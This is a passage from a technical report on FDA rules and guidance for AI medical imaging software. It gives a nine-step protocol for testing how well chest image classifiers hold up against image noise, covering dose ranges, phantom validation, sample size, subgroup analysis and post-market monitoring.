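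Some binding rules mention image quality. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers programs that draw a clinician's attention to possible abnormalities. Their labelling must describe situations in which they may fail, such as poor image quality in certain groups of patients. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a similar requirement for quantitative imaging software. Manufacturers must also list the compatible equipment and imaging protocols, and report test results with confidence intervals and a breakdown by relevant confounders. The noise level at which a classifier fails in a well-designed sweep could support a warning about image quality.

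FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test how well a device performs when its input changes in reasonably foreseeable ways, to the extent that the risk justifies it. It also recommends that they describe the equipment and conditions used to produce their test images, analyse results separately by type of equipment, and explain how they chose any decision threshold. Phantom and simulated data can contribute to studies of whether a device gives repeatable results.

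The draft doesn't treat such tests as a substitute for clinical evidence. It recommends that test images generally come from different sites than the training images, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For programs that help a clinician interpret an image, the main evidence is usually a study comparing how readers perform with and without the program. The FDA also warns that if all the diseased cases come from the same instrument, a classifier can learn features of the instrument instead of the disease. A noise sweep could easily miss that fault, because mild noise may leave those features visible.

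As of October 2026 the guidance was still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a top priority for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The Congressional Research Service describes a separate debate about devices already on sale, in which some call for new powers to monitor performance in hospitals and others think existing powers are enough. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure real-world performance.

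### A protocol for a useful noise sweep

A sweep that follows these steps would answer most of the objections above.

1. **Find the range.** Collect exposure records from the clinics where the classifier will work, separately for bedside and standing patients. Express the noise levels as fractions of the usual dose, such as 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Cover the lowest exposure that the clinics produce, then go one step further to look for a failure level.

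2. **Simulate the noise from raw data.** Use the detector's measured noise power spectrum and include electronic noise. If only processed images are available, calibrate the noise on a phantom and describe the dose levels as approximate.

3. **Check the simulation on a phantom.** Take repeated real images at each dose and compare their noise with the simulated noise. Run the classifier on both. The phantom needs realistic lesions if the task is to find lesions. Peng and colleagues suggest 3D-printed nodules, while noting that it may be hard to reproduce different kinds.

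4. **Process the images as the clinic would.** Add the noise before contrast enhancement, noise reduction and resizing.

5. **Fix the threshold and the acceptable loss beforehand.** Suppose the limit is a 5-point fall in sensitivity, and noise changes 10% of the calls on diseased patients, equally in both directions. The test then needs about 314 diseased patients for an 80% chance of showing that the fall is within the limit.

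6. **Report every kind of error.** This means sensitivity, specificity, AUC, calibration and flip rate, with confidence intervals. If the software rejects images that are too noisy, report how many diseased patients it rejects. Otherwise a program could appear more accurate simply by refusing to assess the sickest patients.

7. **Analyse subgroups.** Separate the results by view, body size, age, sex, equipment and lesion size. Repeat part of the sweep on images with low contrast or poor positioning to see whether the faults make each other worse.

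8. **Repeat the random parts.** Use several draws of noise for each image and score each draw separately. If the conclusion concerns a training method, train the network many times. With 14% of training runs producing a fragile network, as in the phantom study, it takes 20 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A manufacturer that will sell one trained network should test that network.

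9. **Test the classifier on patients at other hospitals.** Run it in the background at first, so that its results don't affect care, and compare them with diagnoses that don't depend on the same image. Record the exposure of each image and continue to monitor both exposure and performance after the classifier enters routine use.

The sweep is still useful in the last step because it predicts the loss of sensitivity due to noise. Suppose the degradation curve predicts a loss of 2 percentage points at the exposures recorded at a new hospital. If sensitivity is actually 9 points lower, noise probably explains only a small part of the drop. Raising the radiation dose would then put patients at more risk without fixing most of the problem, so the hospital should look first at positioning, equipment and differences between its patients and those in the original test.
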